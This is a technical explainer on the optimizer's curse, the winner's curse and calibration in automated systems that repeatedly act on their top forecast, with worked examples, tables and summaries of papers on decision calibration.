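# Selection bias and overconfidence in automated systems that repeatedly act on their most confident forecast

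## The loop and the words needed to describe it

A forecast-and-act loop is an automated system that forecasts the result of each of several options, acts on one of them, and starts again. Examples include trading programs and the software that websites use to choose between versions of a page. Most of these systems choose the option with the best forecast. This is sensible, but the forecast for the chosen option tends to be too high, because a forecast that errs upwards is more likely to be the highest. This happens even when the forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average. Decision analysts usually call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006).

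A loop that runs hundreds of times repeats the error hundreds of times, and anyone who budgets on its forecasts is counting on gains that will not arrive. People often mean different things by "confident", "unbiased" and "calibrated" in this setting, so it helps to define these terms before asking why the error occurs.

### One cycle

A cycle has six steps:

1. List the options.
2. Forecast the result of each.
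3. Rank the options by some number taken from the forecasts.
4. Act on the top one.
5. Record the result.
6. Go back to step 1 with a new list.

The list in step 1 can include doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) treats both as ordinary actions with their own value. It also condenses steps 2 to 4 into one line. For each action, the agent averages the utility (a number for how good a result is) over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its forecast probability, and then takes the action with the highest average.

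Real loops have more parts. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Raven-Agent, a program that trades on Polymarket, an exchange for contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Such an exchange is called a prediction market. Raven-Agent scans the open markets, collects recent news, and estimates the probability that each contract will pay. It scores the contracts, drops those below a threshold, and keeps the top four. It then sets a stake for each, throws out any order that breaks its risk limits, submits the rest, reviews its holdings, and repeats as new markets and news come in. Taking four options instead of the simple loop's one changes little here, since all four come from the top of the ranking.

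People run the same cycle by hand. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that show different versions of a product to random groups of users, compute the average outcome for each version, and deploy the version with the highest average. Each experiment is one cycle, so a company that tests something new every week is running the loop, whether or not software makes the final decision.

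### Three rules that all pass for "most confident"

"Acting on the most confident forecast" can describe at least three rules. The system may pick the option with the highest stated probability of success. It may pick the one with the highest estimated value, which also accounts for the benefit of success and the resources the attempt takes. Where there is a market, it may pick the option with the largest edge, which is the system's probability minus the probability implied by the market price.

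Three invented contracts are enough to show how the rules differ. Each pays one dollar if its event happens. The formulas are the ones Wang and colleagues use, before fees, and bold marks the contract chosen under each rule.

| Contract | Price (q) | Stated probability (p) | Estimated value per dollar staked (p/q − 1) | Edge (p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | **0.95** | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.33 | **0.15** |
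| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | **1.00** | 0.05 |

Each of the three rules picks a different contract from the same forecasts. In the last two columns, the edge is the expected profit per contract and the ratio is the expected profit per dollar spent. A dollar buys twenty contracts at C's price and barely more than one at A's.

Raven-Agent uses another variant, which multiplies the value per dollar by 30 and divides by the number of days until the contract settles. Contracts that tie up money for longer therefore score lower. If A settles in one day, B in 60 and C in 300, their scores are 0.32, 0.17 and 0.10, so A moves from last on value per dollar to first.

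The choice of rule also determines which forecasting errors matter. Overstating the probability by one percentage point raises the estimated value per dollar by about 0.01 for contract A and by 0.20 for contract C. A system that ranks by value per dollar will therefore tend to buy cheap contracts whose probabilities it has slightly overestimated, while one that ranks by stated probability will rarely buy cheap contracts.

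"Confidence" is therefore best used only for the number a system uses to rank its options, stating each time which number that is. In Raven-Agent, it is the time-adjusted score. The forecasting module also records a separate "confidence level" beside each probability, but the program uses that to reject weak forecasts.

### True value, estimate, noise

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints the pages on which Smith and Winkler set out their terms. The true value of an option is the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate is what the analyst gets with the resources actually at hand. In their illustration, a $50,000 consulting study produces the estimate, and working out the true value might cost millions. Write μ for the true value and V for the estimate. The difference is noise, ε:

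V = μ + ε

The overstatement is the same difference, taken for the option that the system chose:

overstatement = V − μ, for the chosen option

The true value also differs from the result. A contract with a true probability of 0.60 is worth 60 cents, but it pays either a dollar or nothing. The result in step 5 of the loop is a single draw from a distribution whose average is the true value, so it can't reveal the overstatement in that cycle. A log of results over many cycles can reveal the average overstatement, because the luck in the individual results tends to cancel.

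The literature has no settled name for this quantity. Smith and Winkler call its average the "expected disappointment", and Ben-Haim calls it regret. Berman and colleagues call it the selective winner's curse and use "regret" for the true value of the best option on the list minus the true value of the option chosen. Their usage is more helpful because it separates overstatement, which is how far off the claim about the chosen option was, from what the system lost by choosing that option, which is calculated without the estimate.

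A system is overconfident when the probabilities it states are higher than the share of cases in which the events happen. If it gives a probability of 80% to each of a hundred events and sixty of them occur, it is overconfident at the 80% level, whether or not it acted on any of them.

### Unbiased and calibrated

These two words cause the most trouble. Both mean that the estimates are right on average, but they differ in what one holds fixed while taking the average.

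Unbiased: E[V | μ] = μ

Calibrated: E[μ | V] = V

E stands for the average, and the bar means "given". An estimate is unbiased if repeated estimates of an option with a known true value, each with fresh noise, average to that value. It is calibrated if the true values of all options that received the same estimate average to that estimate. With probabilities, for example, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

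van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, put the two side by side for the simplest case. True values follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and the noise is normal with standard deviation s. The raw estimate is unbiased. But among options with the same estimate V, the average true value is

E[μ | V] = V × τ² / (τ² + s²)

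When the two standard deviations are equal, the fraction is one half. An option truly worth 1 gets estimates that average 1, but options with an estimate of 2 are also worth only 1 on average. This is because moderate options are much more common than excellent ones, so an estimate of 2 usually comes from a moderate option for which noise raised the estimate.

Halving every estimate makes the estimates calibrated but biased, because those for an option truly worth 1 then average 0.5. No formula gives both properties unless its forecasts are perfect. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, note that an estimator can be unbiased and also be the average true value given the data only if its expected squared error is zero. The proof here uses the two definitions above. If V is unbiased, the average of V × μ equals the average of μ². If V is calibrated, the average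 of V × μ equals the average of V². When (V − μ)² is expanded and averaged, these terms cancel, so the average squared error is zero.

Meteorologists have kept the two directions apart for decades. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) splits the joint distribution of forecasts and observations in two ways, into observations given forecasts and forecasts given observations, and calls the first "calibration". The first is also the one that matters for a forecast-and-act loop, because the system knows only its estimate, not the true value, when it acts. A guarantee about options whose true value is 1 is of little use to an operator looking at an estimate of 2.

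A log can also be used to check calibration, since outcomes average out to true values. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes the two usual methods. A reliability diagram plots the average outcome at each forecast level against the forecast, and calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A regression of outcomes on forecasts should give an intercept of zero and a slope of one if the forecasts are calibrated. With equal standard deviations, the raw estimates above would give a slope of one half.

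Calibration has weaker and stronger versions. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) distinguishes auto-calibration, under which outcomes match the forecast among the cases that share that forecast, from marginal calibration, under which they need only match over all cases pooled together. Auto-calibration implies marginal calibration, but not the reverse. For example, raw estimates that average zero, for options that also average zero, match when pooled but are still off by half at every forecast level. Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. Simeone gives the example of a forecaster that ignores its data and always states the overall average, which is perfectly calibrated but gives a loop no way to rank its options.

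### A running example

A simple version of the loop can be worked out exactly. In each cycle, the system estimates the values of 10 new options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is the true value plus independent normal noise, also with standard deviation 1. The system learns nothing from one cycle to the next. Every estimate is unbiased, and the estimates as a group average zero, as the true values do.

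| | Average per cycle | Total over 250 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the chosen option | 2.18 | 544 |
| True value of the chosen option | 1.09 | 272 |
| True value of the best option on the list | 1.54 | 385 |
| True value of an option picked at random | 0 | 0 |

The loop's winning estimates total 544, but the actual results total 272. The average overstatement is 1.09 per cycle, exactly half of the average winning estimate of 2.18, as in the formula above. The next section derives the 2.18.

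Over a run of 250 cycles, the total estimated value exceeds the total delivered value by an average of 272, with a standard deviation of about 13 between runs, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall. The fault is much harder to see in a single cycle. The chosen option is worth more than its estimate about one time in eleven, so an operator who looks at a handful of cycles may find some that turned out better than estimated.

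The loop chooses well. Picking at random would deliver nothing on average, and a system with perfect knowledge would deliver 385, so the loop captures about 71% of the possible gain. Average regret is 0.45 per cycle, less than half the average overstatement. Halving every estimate would cut the promised total to 272 but leave the delivered total unchanged, because the same option would still rank first in each cycle.

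In other set-ups too, picking the highest estimate can improve the choice while overstating its value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of noise apart. Picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, against 33% for a random pick, but overstates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The original paper had reported an overstatement of 0.22, which the correction attributes to a simulation error. When the three options are equally good, no choice is better than another, and the overstatement rises to 0.85.

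The overstatement may not matter to an operator who only needs to know which option to take. It starts to cost money when someone relies on the size of the estimate, for instance to decide whether acting is worth the price. Berman and colleagues give this as a main reason for wanting an accurate figure for the winner. Suppose that each cycle of the running example costs 1.5 to carry out, and that the operator keeps the loop going because the winning estimates average 2.18. According to those estimates, 250 cycles earn a profit of 169. They actually lose 103, even though the system picks well throughout.

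## Why the option that looks best is overestimated

In the running example, every estimate is unbiased, yet the winning estimates average 2.18 while the chosen options are worth 1.09 on average. Smith and Winkler proved that when estimates are unbiased and a decision maker always takes the option with the highest one, the average overstatement is never below zero. In practice it is nearly always above zero. Its size depends on the number of options, the noise in the estimates, the spacing of the true values, and how the errors are related to each other.

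### The theorem and its proof

Take n options with true values μ₁ to μₙ and unbiased estimates V₁ to Vₙ. Let c be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. The theorem is

E[V_c − μ_c] ≥ 0

so the estimate of the chosen option is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The proof, in the form Ben-Haim gives, compares c with b:

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

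The first step holds because b is truly best, so μ_b is at least as large as μ_c. The second holds because c has the highest estimate, so V_c is at least as large as V_b. The right end is the error in the estimate of b, which averages zero because that estimate is unbiased. The left end is always at least as large as the right end, so its average is at least zero.

The error of c averages more than zero, even though the error of every single option averages zero. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026), a blog post by a statistician, recalls being confused by this for a long time. It happens because noise helps determine which option is c, whereas the true values alone determine which one is b. For example, the errors of the seventh option on the list average zero over all cycles, but more than zero over the cycles in which it wins, because high noise is part of why it won.

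The proof doesn't assume normal distributions, independent errors or equal noise. In *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) add that the average overstatement is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong option.

### From a sign to a size

The theorem gives only the sign of the error. Its size depends on the distributions, and the simplest case has n options that are all truly worth the same, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The average overstatement is then the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest draw is below some number v only if all n draws are, so

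P(highest draw ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

where F(v) is the probability that a single draw is at most v. Integration then gives the average. It is 1/√π, or 0.56, for two draws and 1.5/√π, or 0.85, for three. Larger lists generally need a computer.

In the running example, the true values and the noise each have a variance of 1. They are independent, so their variances add, and the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × 1.414 = 2.18. On average, half of that is noise because the two variances are equal, so the chosen option's true value averages 1.09. The same steps work for lists of other lengths.

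| Options per cycle | Average highest standard normal draw | Average winning estimate | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.89 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The second column also gives the overstatement when all the options are equally good, in standard deviations of the noise. Smith and Winkler computed it for up to ten options. For 30 options, Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence gives about two standard deviations, as quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

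The overstatement grows as the list of options gets longer, but ever more slowly. Going from 10 options to 1,000 only slightly more than doubles it. The true value of the chosen option rises at the same rate, so a longer list isn't a mistake in itself.

Noise is different. Write τ for the standard deviation of the true values, s for that of the noise, and m for the number in the table's second column. Then

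average overstatement = m × s² / √(τ² + s²)

average true value of the chosen option = m × τ² / √(τ² + s²)

More noise lowers the true value of the chosen option and increases the overstatement. If the noise in the running example doubles from 1 to 2, the overstatement rises from 1.09 to 2.75 and the true value of the chosen option falls to 0.69. If the noise is instead 0.5, the overstatement is only 0.34 and the true value rises to 1.38.

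Comparing more options often makes each estimate noisier. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a web page with noise of 1, then tests forty versions with the same total number of visitors. Each version now gets a quarter as many visitors, so the noise doubles. The winning estimate averages 4.83, more than twice what it was with ten versions, but the winning version is worth only 0.97 on average, slightly less than the earlier 1.09. A manager who looked only at the estimates would conclude that the larger test had worked much better.

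### Too high compared with what?

The middle term of the proof, V_c − μ_b, measures the winning estimate against the truly best option instead of the chosen one. Its average can't be negative either, so the winning estimate tends to exceed even what a perfect choice would have delivered. Berman and colleagues call this difference the global winner's curse. It is smaller than their selective winner's curse, which is the overstatement V_c − μ_c, by the regret:

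selective − global = regret

In the running example, the averages are 1.09, 0.64 and 0.45. The selective measure is the one to use for budgeting. Berman and colleagues consider it useful for a policymaker who wants to predict the return from an intervention that won a large study. They connect the global measure with the case of a company that already has a well-tested default and wants to know whether a challenger beats it.

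Confusing the two measures can make the problem look much smaller than it is. This probably happened in Smith and Winkler's table for three options with evenly spaced true values. The table below compares some of their original figures with those in their 2007 correction. The separation is the distance between neighbouring true values, in units of the noise.

| Separation | Chance of picking the best option | Average overstatement (corrected) | Figure first printed |
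|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 1.4 | 83% | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The correction doesn't describe the simulation error behind the old figures. The old figures in the last column match the average of V_c − μ_b, so the simulation may have subtracted the true value of the best option instead of that of the chosen option. At a separation of 1.0, for instance, the winning estimate averages 1.22. Subtracting the best option's true value of 1 gives the old figure of 0.22. The chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average, because the system picks a worse option 27% of the time, and subtracting that gives the corrected figure of 0.54. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes.

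Either way, the overstatement shrinks as the options move apart, because noise then rarely changes which one wins, and a system that always picked the truly best option would have no overstatement on average. Regret, the gap between the last two columns, is zero when the options are equally good, peaks at a separation of about one, and falls again as mistakes become rare.

### Shared errors and unequal noise

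Everything so far assumes that the estimates have independent errors, but real estimates often share an input. Smith and Winkler mention several plans for developing one oil field that all use the same estimate of the oil in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but their ranking barely changes.

In one illustration, two options are equally good, and the estimate for each is either too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winning estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the winning estimate is too high as often as it is too low, and the average overstatement is zero. The effect is largest when the errors always go in opposite directions, because one estimate is then always too high.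 Something close to this can happen with rival candidates in an election, because overestimating one candidate's probability of winning means underestimating another's.

In the running example, if half of the noise variance is common to all ten options, the average overstatement falls from 1.09 to 0.63 and the true value of the chosen option rises from 1.09 to 1.26. The common noise still matters for budgeting because it can raise or lower all the forecasts in a given cycle, and it averages out only over many cycles in which it takes new values.

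Unequal noise increases the overestimate, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to an option whose value is poorly known. If ten options are equally good, but nine have noise of 1 and one has noise of 3, the noisy one has the highest estimate about 31% of the time instead of 10%. When it does, its estimate is too high by about 3.3 on average, compared with about 1.5 when one of the others is highest. The average overestimate across all cycles is about 2.1, up from 1.54 when all ten have noise of 1, and the noisy option accounts for about half of it.

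When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest one can select the wrong option as well as overestimate its value. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labeled 50, with no error. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but the commenter added the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die to each label, which produced labels between 36 and 60. Picking the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50. A sound discount is larger for the noisier boxes, so it can change which box is chosen, unlike in the running example.

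### When the forecasts are optimistic too

Chosen options can also disappoint because forecasters are too optimistic about every option. If every estimate in the case of ten equally good options is also 0.5 too high, the total overstatement is 2.04, of which selection contributes 1.54, or about 75%. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö call the part due to general optimism "systematic bias" and the part that would remain without it "selection bias".

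They estimated both parts for 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure projects made between 2000 and 2014, each with 1 to 33 alternatives. For costs the signs are reversed, because the alternative that looks cheapest is the one whose cost is most likely to be underestimated. The projects overran their estimates by $2.77 billion, and systematic bias explained only about 24% of that. Training or penalizing the estimators, which are common responses to overruns, might therefore have done fairly little to reduce them.

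The split between selection and general optimism is less certain than the total shortfall. Nobody learned what the rejected alternatives would have cost, so Vilkkumaa and Liesiö had to model how true and estimated costs are distributed and fit that model to incomplete data. The operator of a loop has the same difficulty if the log contains results only for chosen options. In Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's simulations, an ordinary regression on the chosen alternatives tended to overestimate how much of the shortfall came from general optimism. An operator could easily make the same mistake and spend months looking for a general bias in a forecaster that has none.

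### Accepting anything above a threshold

A system can overestimate the value of the options it acts on even when they don't compete with each other. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a decision maker who "satisfices", or settles for whatever is good enough, by accepting any option whose estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. The estimates of an option with a given true value average to that value, so discarding the low ones makes the average of the rest too high.

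If the loop in the running example gets one option per cycle and acts whenever the estimate is above 1, it acts in about 24% of cycles. The options it accepts have an average estimate of 1.83, but those options are worth 0.92 on average. Without the threshold, the estimates would not be too high on average.

Marks considers this the most general of the curses, with good reason. An option ranks first exactly when its estimate exceeds the highest estimate among its rivals, so that rival estimate acts as a threshold that changes from cycle to cycle. Some real loops, including Raven-Agent, apply both rules.

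The threshold version may also be the older one in print. Brown (1974), in *A note on the apparent bias of net revenue estimates for capital investment projects*, observed that the forecasts for projects a firm adopts will seem optimistic, because the firm turns down projects with low forecasts. Harrison and March (1984), in *Decision making and postdecision surprises*, studied the gap between what a decision maker expects and what follows, and called it "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler credit both papers with noticing the effect. They added the name, a general proof, and the argument that the curse affects any optimization based on imperfect estimates.

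Rogard, Lu and Gelman independently reached much the same result in 2007. They studied decision trees in which chance leads to one of many branches and the decision maker then picks the better-looking of two options. Adding up the winning estimates across the branches overstates the value of the whole tree, even if each pick is the best available. This setup resembles a forecast-and-act loop with two options per cycle.

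### Regression to the mean

People often explain the optimizer's curse as regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to come from things that are less extreme. This is correct in the running example, where options are worth half their estimates on average whether or not the system picks them. The overstatement comes entirely from the system acting on high estimates.

Regression to the mean also applies to low estimates. Options with an estimate of −2 are worth −1 on average, so estimates at the bottom of the list are too low. The winner's curse is one-sided only because the system acts on the highest estimate. In about one cycle in a thousand, all ten estimates are negative, and then even the highest is too low on average.

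The theorem also applies when there is no population mean to regress towards. The three evenly spaced options above have fixed true values. If someone estimated them repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, the winning estimate would still be too high on average.

### The winner's curse in auctions

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the auction version before any of these papers, in *Competitive bidding in high-risk situations* (1971). Thaler (1988) sets out their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for the right to drill on land that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own unbiased estimate. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is likely to be the one that overestimated the oil most.

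The winner's curse in auctions is mathematically similar to the optimizer's curse, but it differs in who makes the estimates and who sees them. In an auction, many bidders each estimate the value of one object, and the auction selects among the bidders. In a forecast-and-act loop, one system estimates many objects and selects among them itself. That system can use all the estimates, while a bidder sees only their own and has to work out what winning would reveal about the others. Capen and colleagues wrote that a bidder who beats 50 rivals should feel ill, because winning against so many suggests that the bidder overestimated the object's value.

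Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. The winner may pay more than the object is worth and lose money, or may make a smaller profit than expected. The second, milder outcome corresponds to overstatement. A fully rational bidder avoids both by estimating the object's value given that the bid wins, and bidding less accordingly.

Experiments suggest that correcting for this overestimation is hard. Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions among business students for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, nearly $3 too low, but the winning bids averaged $10.01 because the auctions selected the highest bids.

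Evidence from actual oil leases is more mixed. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 1954 to 1969 and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, after discounting future income at 12.5% a year. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a lower discount rate and other price assumptions, and concluded that the companies had made money. They also calculated, for each of 18 frequent bidders, the factor by which it should have multiplied all its bids to earn the most, assuming its rivals' bids stayed the same. The factor was below one for 12 of them, and the median was 0.68. Many of these companies could therefore have bid too much and still made a profit, which fits the milder form of the curse better than the severe one.

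## Why good calibration can fail on the forecasts that are acted on

Forecasts that are each calibrated can still be wrong on average for the options that a system picks. This can happen when a cycle offers several options, because the choice then depends on all the forecasts together. Calibration looks like better protection against the optimizer's curse than unbiasedness, because the system has its estimates but not the true values. That reasoning holds when each cycle offers a single option, because events with a 60% forecast then happen 60% of the time regardless of which ones the system picks.

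### Ten events with the same chance

Suppose a system forecasts ten events in each cycle and bets on the one with the highest forecast. Every event has a true chance of 60%. Each forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 70%, independently of the others, so the forecasts average 60% and are unbiased. The highest of ten such forecasts lies, on average, ten elevenths of the way up the range, at 50 + 20 × 10/11 ≈ 68%, but the event happens only 60% of the time.

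These forecasts are not calibrated, because events forecast at 68% and events forecast at 52% both happen 60% of the time. Calibrating them means replacing every forecast with 60%. This removes the overstatement, but the system can then no longer use the forecasts to rank events.

Suppose instead that the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 70%, and that each forecast equals the true chance. The top forecast again averages 68%, but now the event happens 68% of the time. Both systems produce the same kind of list, so nobody can tell whether the top forecast is too high without a record of outcomes.

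### Two calibrated forecasts and a bad choice

Calibrating each forecast is not always enough. Suppose that a system chooses between two options in every cycle. It always gives option 1 a 60% chance of success. It gives option 2 either 50% or 70%, equally often, and is right both times. Option 1's true chance moves with option 2's, but more sharply:

| Forecast for option 1 | Forecast for option 2 | True chance of option 1 | True chance of option 2 | Option chosen |
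|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 2 |

This could happen if both options are products whose sales depend on general demand, and only the forecast for option 2 takes demand into account. Both forecasts are calibrated, because option 1 succeeds in 60% of all cycles, as forecast, and option 2 succeeds at whatever rate the system forecasts for it.

The system's forecasts for its picks average 65%, but the picks succeed only 55% of the time. It also picks the worse option in every cycle. Always taking option 1, or always option 2, would succeed 60% of the time, and taking the option with the lower forecast would succeed 65% of the time. In the running example, by contrast, the loop overestimated the value of its picks but chose well.

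A reliability diagram for either option would show good calibration. The overconfidence appears only in a diagram restricted to the forecasts the system acted on, where the 60% forecasts come true 40% of the time.

### When calibration survives selection

Write V₁ to Vₙ for the forecasts in a cycle and Yᵢ for the result of option i. Selection does no harm if

E[Yᵢ | V₁, …, Vₙ] = Vᵢ for every option i

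This condition means that once the system knows an option's own forecast, the other forecasts add no information about that option. The system picks the same option whenever the list of forecasts is the same, and under this condition that option's results average to its forecast. This holds for every possible list, so it also holds on average across all lists. If the system also ranks by something else, such as a market price, the condition has to include that too.

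The condition holds when each forecast is calibrated and the options are independent, as in the running example once the system halves its estimates. It also holds for calibrated forecasts when each cycle has only one option, so those that pass a fixed threshold are still right on average.

Shared influences can make the forecasts that are acted on too high or too low on average. The table shows this for the running example when the ten options share influences and the system still halves its estimates. Each estimate is calibrated on its own in all three rows.

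| What the ten options share | Average halved estimate of the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Half the variance of the true values | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Half the variance of the noise | 0.94 | 1.26 |

Halving a high estimate treats half of it as real. But an option ranks first because its estimate is higher than the others, and anything all ten options share doesn't affect the ranking. If the true values share a component, two thirds of the winner's lead is noise, so the halved estimate is too high. If the noise has a shared component, only a third of the lead is noise, and the halved estimate is too low. Options in the same market or on the same codebase probably share some true value and some noise, so the direction of the error is hard to guess without data.

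*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar condition for two parties who forecast the same event from different data. Each party's forecasts must be accurate within every combination of its own forecast and the other party's latest one. The paper also gives an example in which the parties agree but leave information unused. Alice and Bob each see one random bit, and the event happens if the bits differ. Both always forecast 50%, and neither learns anything from the other's forecast. Their forecasts are calibrated under any selection based on forecasts, even though the two bits together determine whether the event happens. The condition therefore makes the stated probabilities reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has used all the available data.

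### Top-label calibration

Classifiers, which assign a label such as a disease to each case, also compute a probability for every label and report the most probable one. The usual test, confidence calibration, checks whether labels reported with a probability of, for example, 60% are right 60% of the time. This test covers only the reported labels, so it would detect the fault in the two-option example, but it pools the results for all labels.

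Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, show what the pooling can hide. Suppose that a classifier tells half of all patients that they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, each time with a probability of 60%. The diagnosis is right for 20% of the first half and for all of the second. The average is 60%, so the classifier passes the test, but the stated figure is off by 40 points for every patient. Top-label calibration requires the reported probability to be right for each label separately:

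P(Y = c | c, h) = h

where Y is the true label, c the reported label and h its reported probability. A patient who hears "disease 1, 60%" then knows that 60% of the patients who hear the same thing have disease 1.

Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of the problem in practice when they tested a standard image classifier on photographs in ten classes. When the classifier reported a probability of 50% to 60%, it was right about that often overall, but its accuracy was roughly 20% when it predicted one class and roughly 90% when it predicted another. Few images fell in this range, since nearly 92% had a reported probability of at least 90%. In that top group, reported probability and accuracy differed by about one percentage point overall and by five points for the worst class they highlight. Across four networks, the average calibration error was often two to three times as large when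 they measured it separately for each class.

Top-label calibration corrects the probability stated for a pick but doesn't necessarily improve the pick. In the two-option example, it would relabel "option 1, 60%" as "option 1, 40%". The average stated probability would fall from 65% to the true 55%, but the system would keep choosing the worse option. If the system re-ranks its options using the corrected probabilities, its picks change, and someone has to check the new ones.

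### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call forecasts decision calibrated if the average loss that a decision maker computes from the forecasts equals the average loss actually suffered, for every loss function and decision rule in a chosen set. Decision makers covered by that set know their average loss in advance, and can't reduce it by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the set. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call the corresponding guarantees of full calibration "no surprises" and "no regrets".

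Confidence calibration is decision calibration for one narrow task, in which the decision maker either names a label or accepts a fixed loss for saying "I don't know". This is why it gives so little protection in other tasks.

Later work uses a slightly stronger definition that is easier to apply to a loop. For each action a,

E[Y − V | the forecasts lead to action a] = 0

where V is the whole list of forecasts and Y the whole list of results. The forecasts must be right on average among the cycles in which the system takes option 1, again among those in which it takes option 2, and so on. The average overstatement is then zero, because it is zero for each action.

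The definition also covers the options that the system rejects. In the two-option example, the forecast for option 1 is 20 points too high when the system takes option 1, and 20 points too low when it takes option 2. A check of only the options taken would miss the second error. If the system corrects both errors, its forecast for option 1 is 40% in one case and 80% in the other. It takes option 2 at 50% when the forecast for option 1 is 40%, and takes option 1 when the forecast is 80%. Its forecasts for the options it takes then average 65%, and it succeeds 65% of the time.

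Decision calibration requires much less data than full calibration. Full calibration requires results to match the forecasts for every possible list of forecasts, where a list has one forecast for each option. With ten options and forecasts in steps of 10%, there are about 26 billion such lists. Decision calibration requires only ten averages in each of ten groups, with one group for each option the system could choose.

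This is still difficult to check in some loops. The operator needs the results of rejected options. Contracts on a prediction market settle whether or not the system bought them, but nobody learns how a coding agent would have done on a task it declined. The actions also have to recur. If every cycle brings new options, the operator has to group them by type, such as "buy a contract priced below ten cents", and errors can remain within a group. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a similar weakness of ordinary calibration. A disease forecast can be right for the whole population and wrong for patients with a particular medical history. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within each of many subgroups.

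Forecasts can also be miscalibrated without making decisions worse. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing from these errors, because correcting the forecasts would not change their actions. However, they would expect to be right 60% of the time and would be right 80% of the time.

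### Learning it while acting

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) presents a forecasting algorithm for a system that acts repeatedly. In each round, the system forecasts the payoff of every action, takes the action with the highest forecast, and then compares the forecasts with the results. For each action, the algorithm keeps the average forecast error small across the rounds in which the system takes that action, even if an adversary chooses the results.

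The guaranteed limit on the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds in the group, so it is about half as large for an action taken 400 times as for one taken 100 times. Forecasts for rare actions can therefore remain badly wrong even after the system has run for many rounds.

The resulting choices have almost no swap regret, meaning that the operator could have gained almost nothing from a rule such as "whenever you took option 1, take option 2 instead". Choices based on the original forecasts in the two-option example do have swap regret, since taking the other option in every cycle would have raised the success rate from 55% to 65%.

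### Acting on forecasts that are only partly calibrated

Even when swap regret is low, a rule that uses more detail from the forecasts might do better. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for a cautious decision maker. This person knows the forecast and what kind of calibration it has, and wants the rule with the highest average payoff in the worst state of the world consistent with both. If the forecasts are decision calibrated, that rule is the best response, the action that would be best if the forecasts were correct.

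Under decision calibration, no other rule based on the forecasts can guarantee a higher average payoff than the best response. Forecast errors cancel out across the cases where each action is chosen, so the best response earns the same average payoff in every possible world. In one of those worlds every forecast is correct, and no other rule based on the forecasts can do better there. This argument requires payoffs that are linear in the outcome, as they are for anyone who maximizes expected value.

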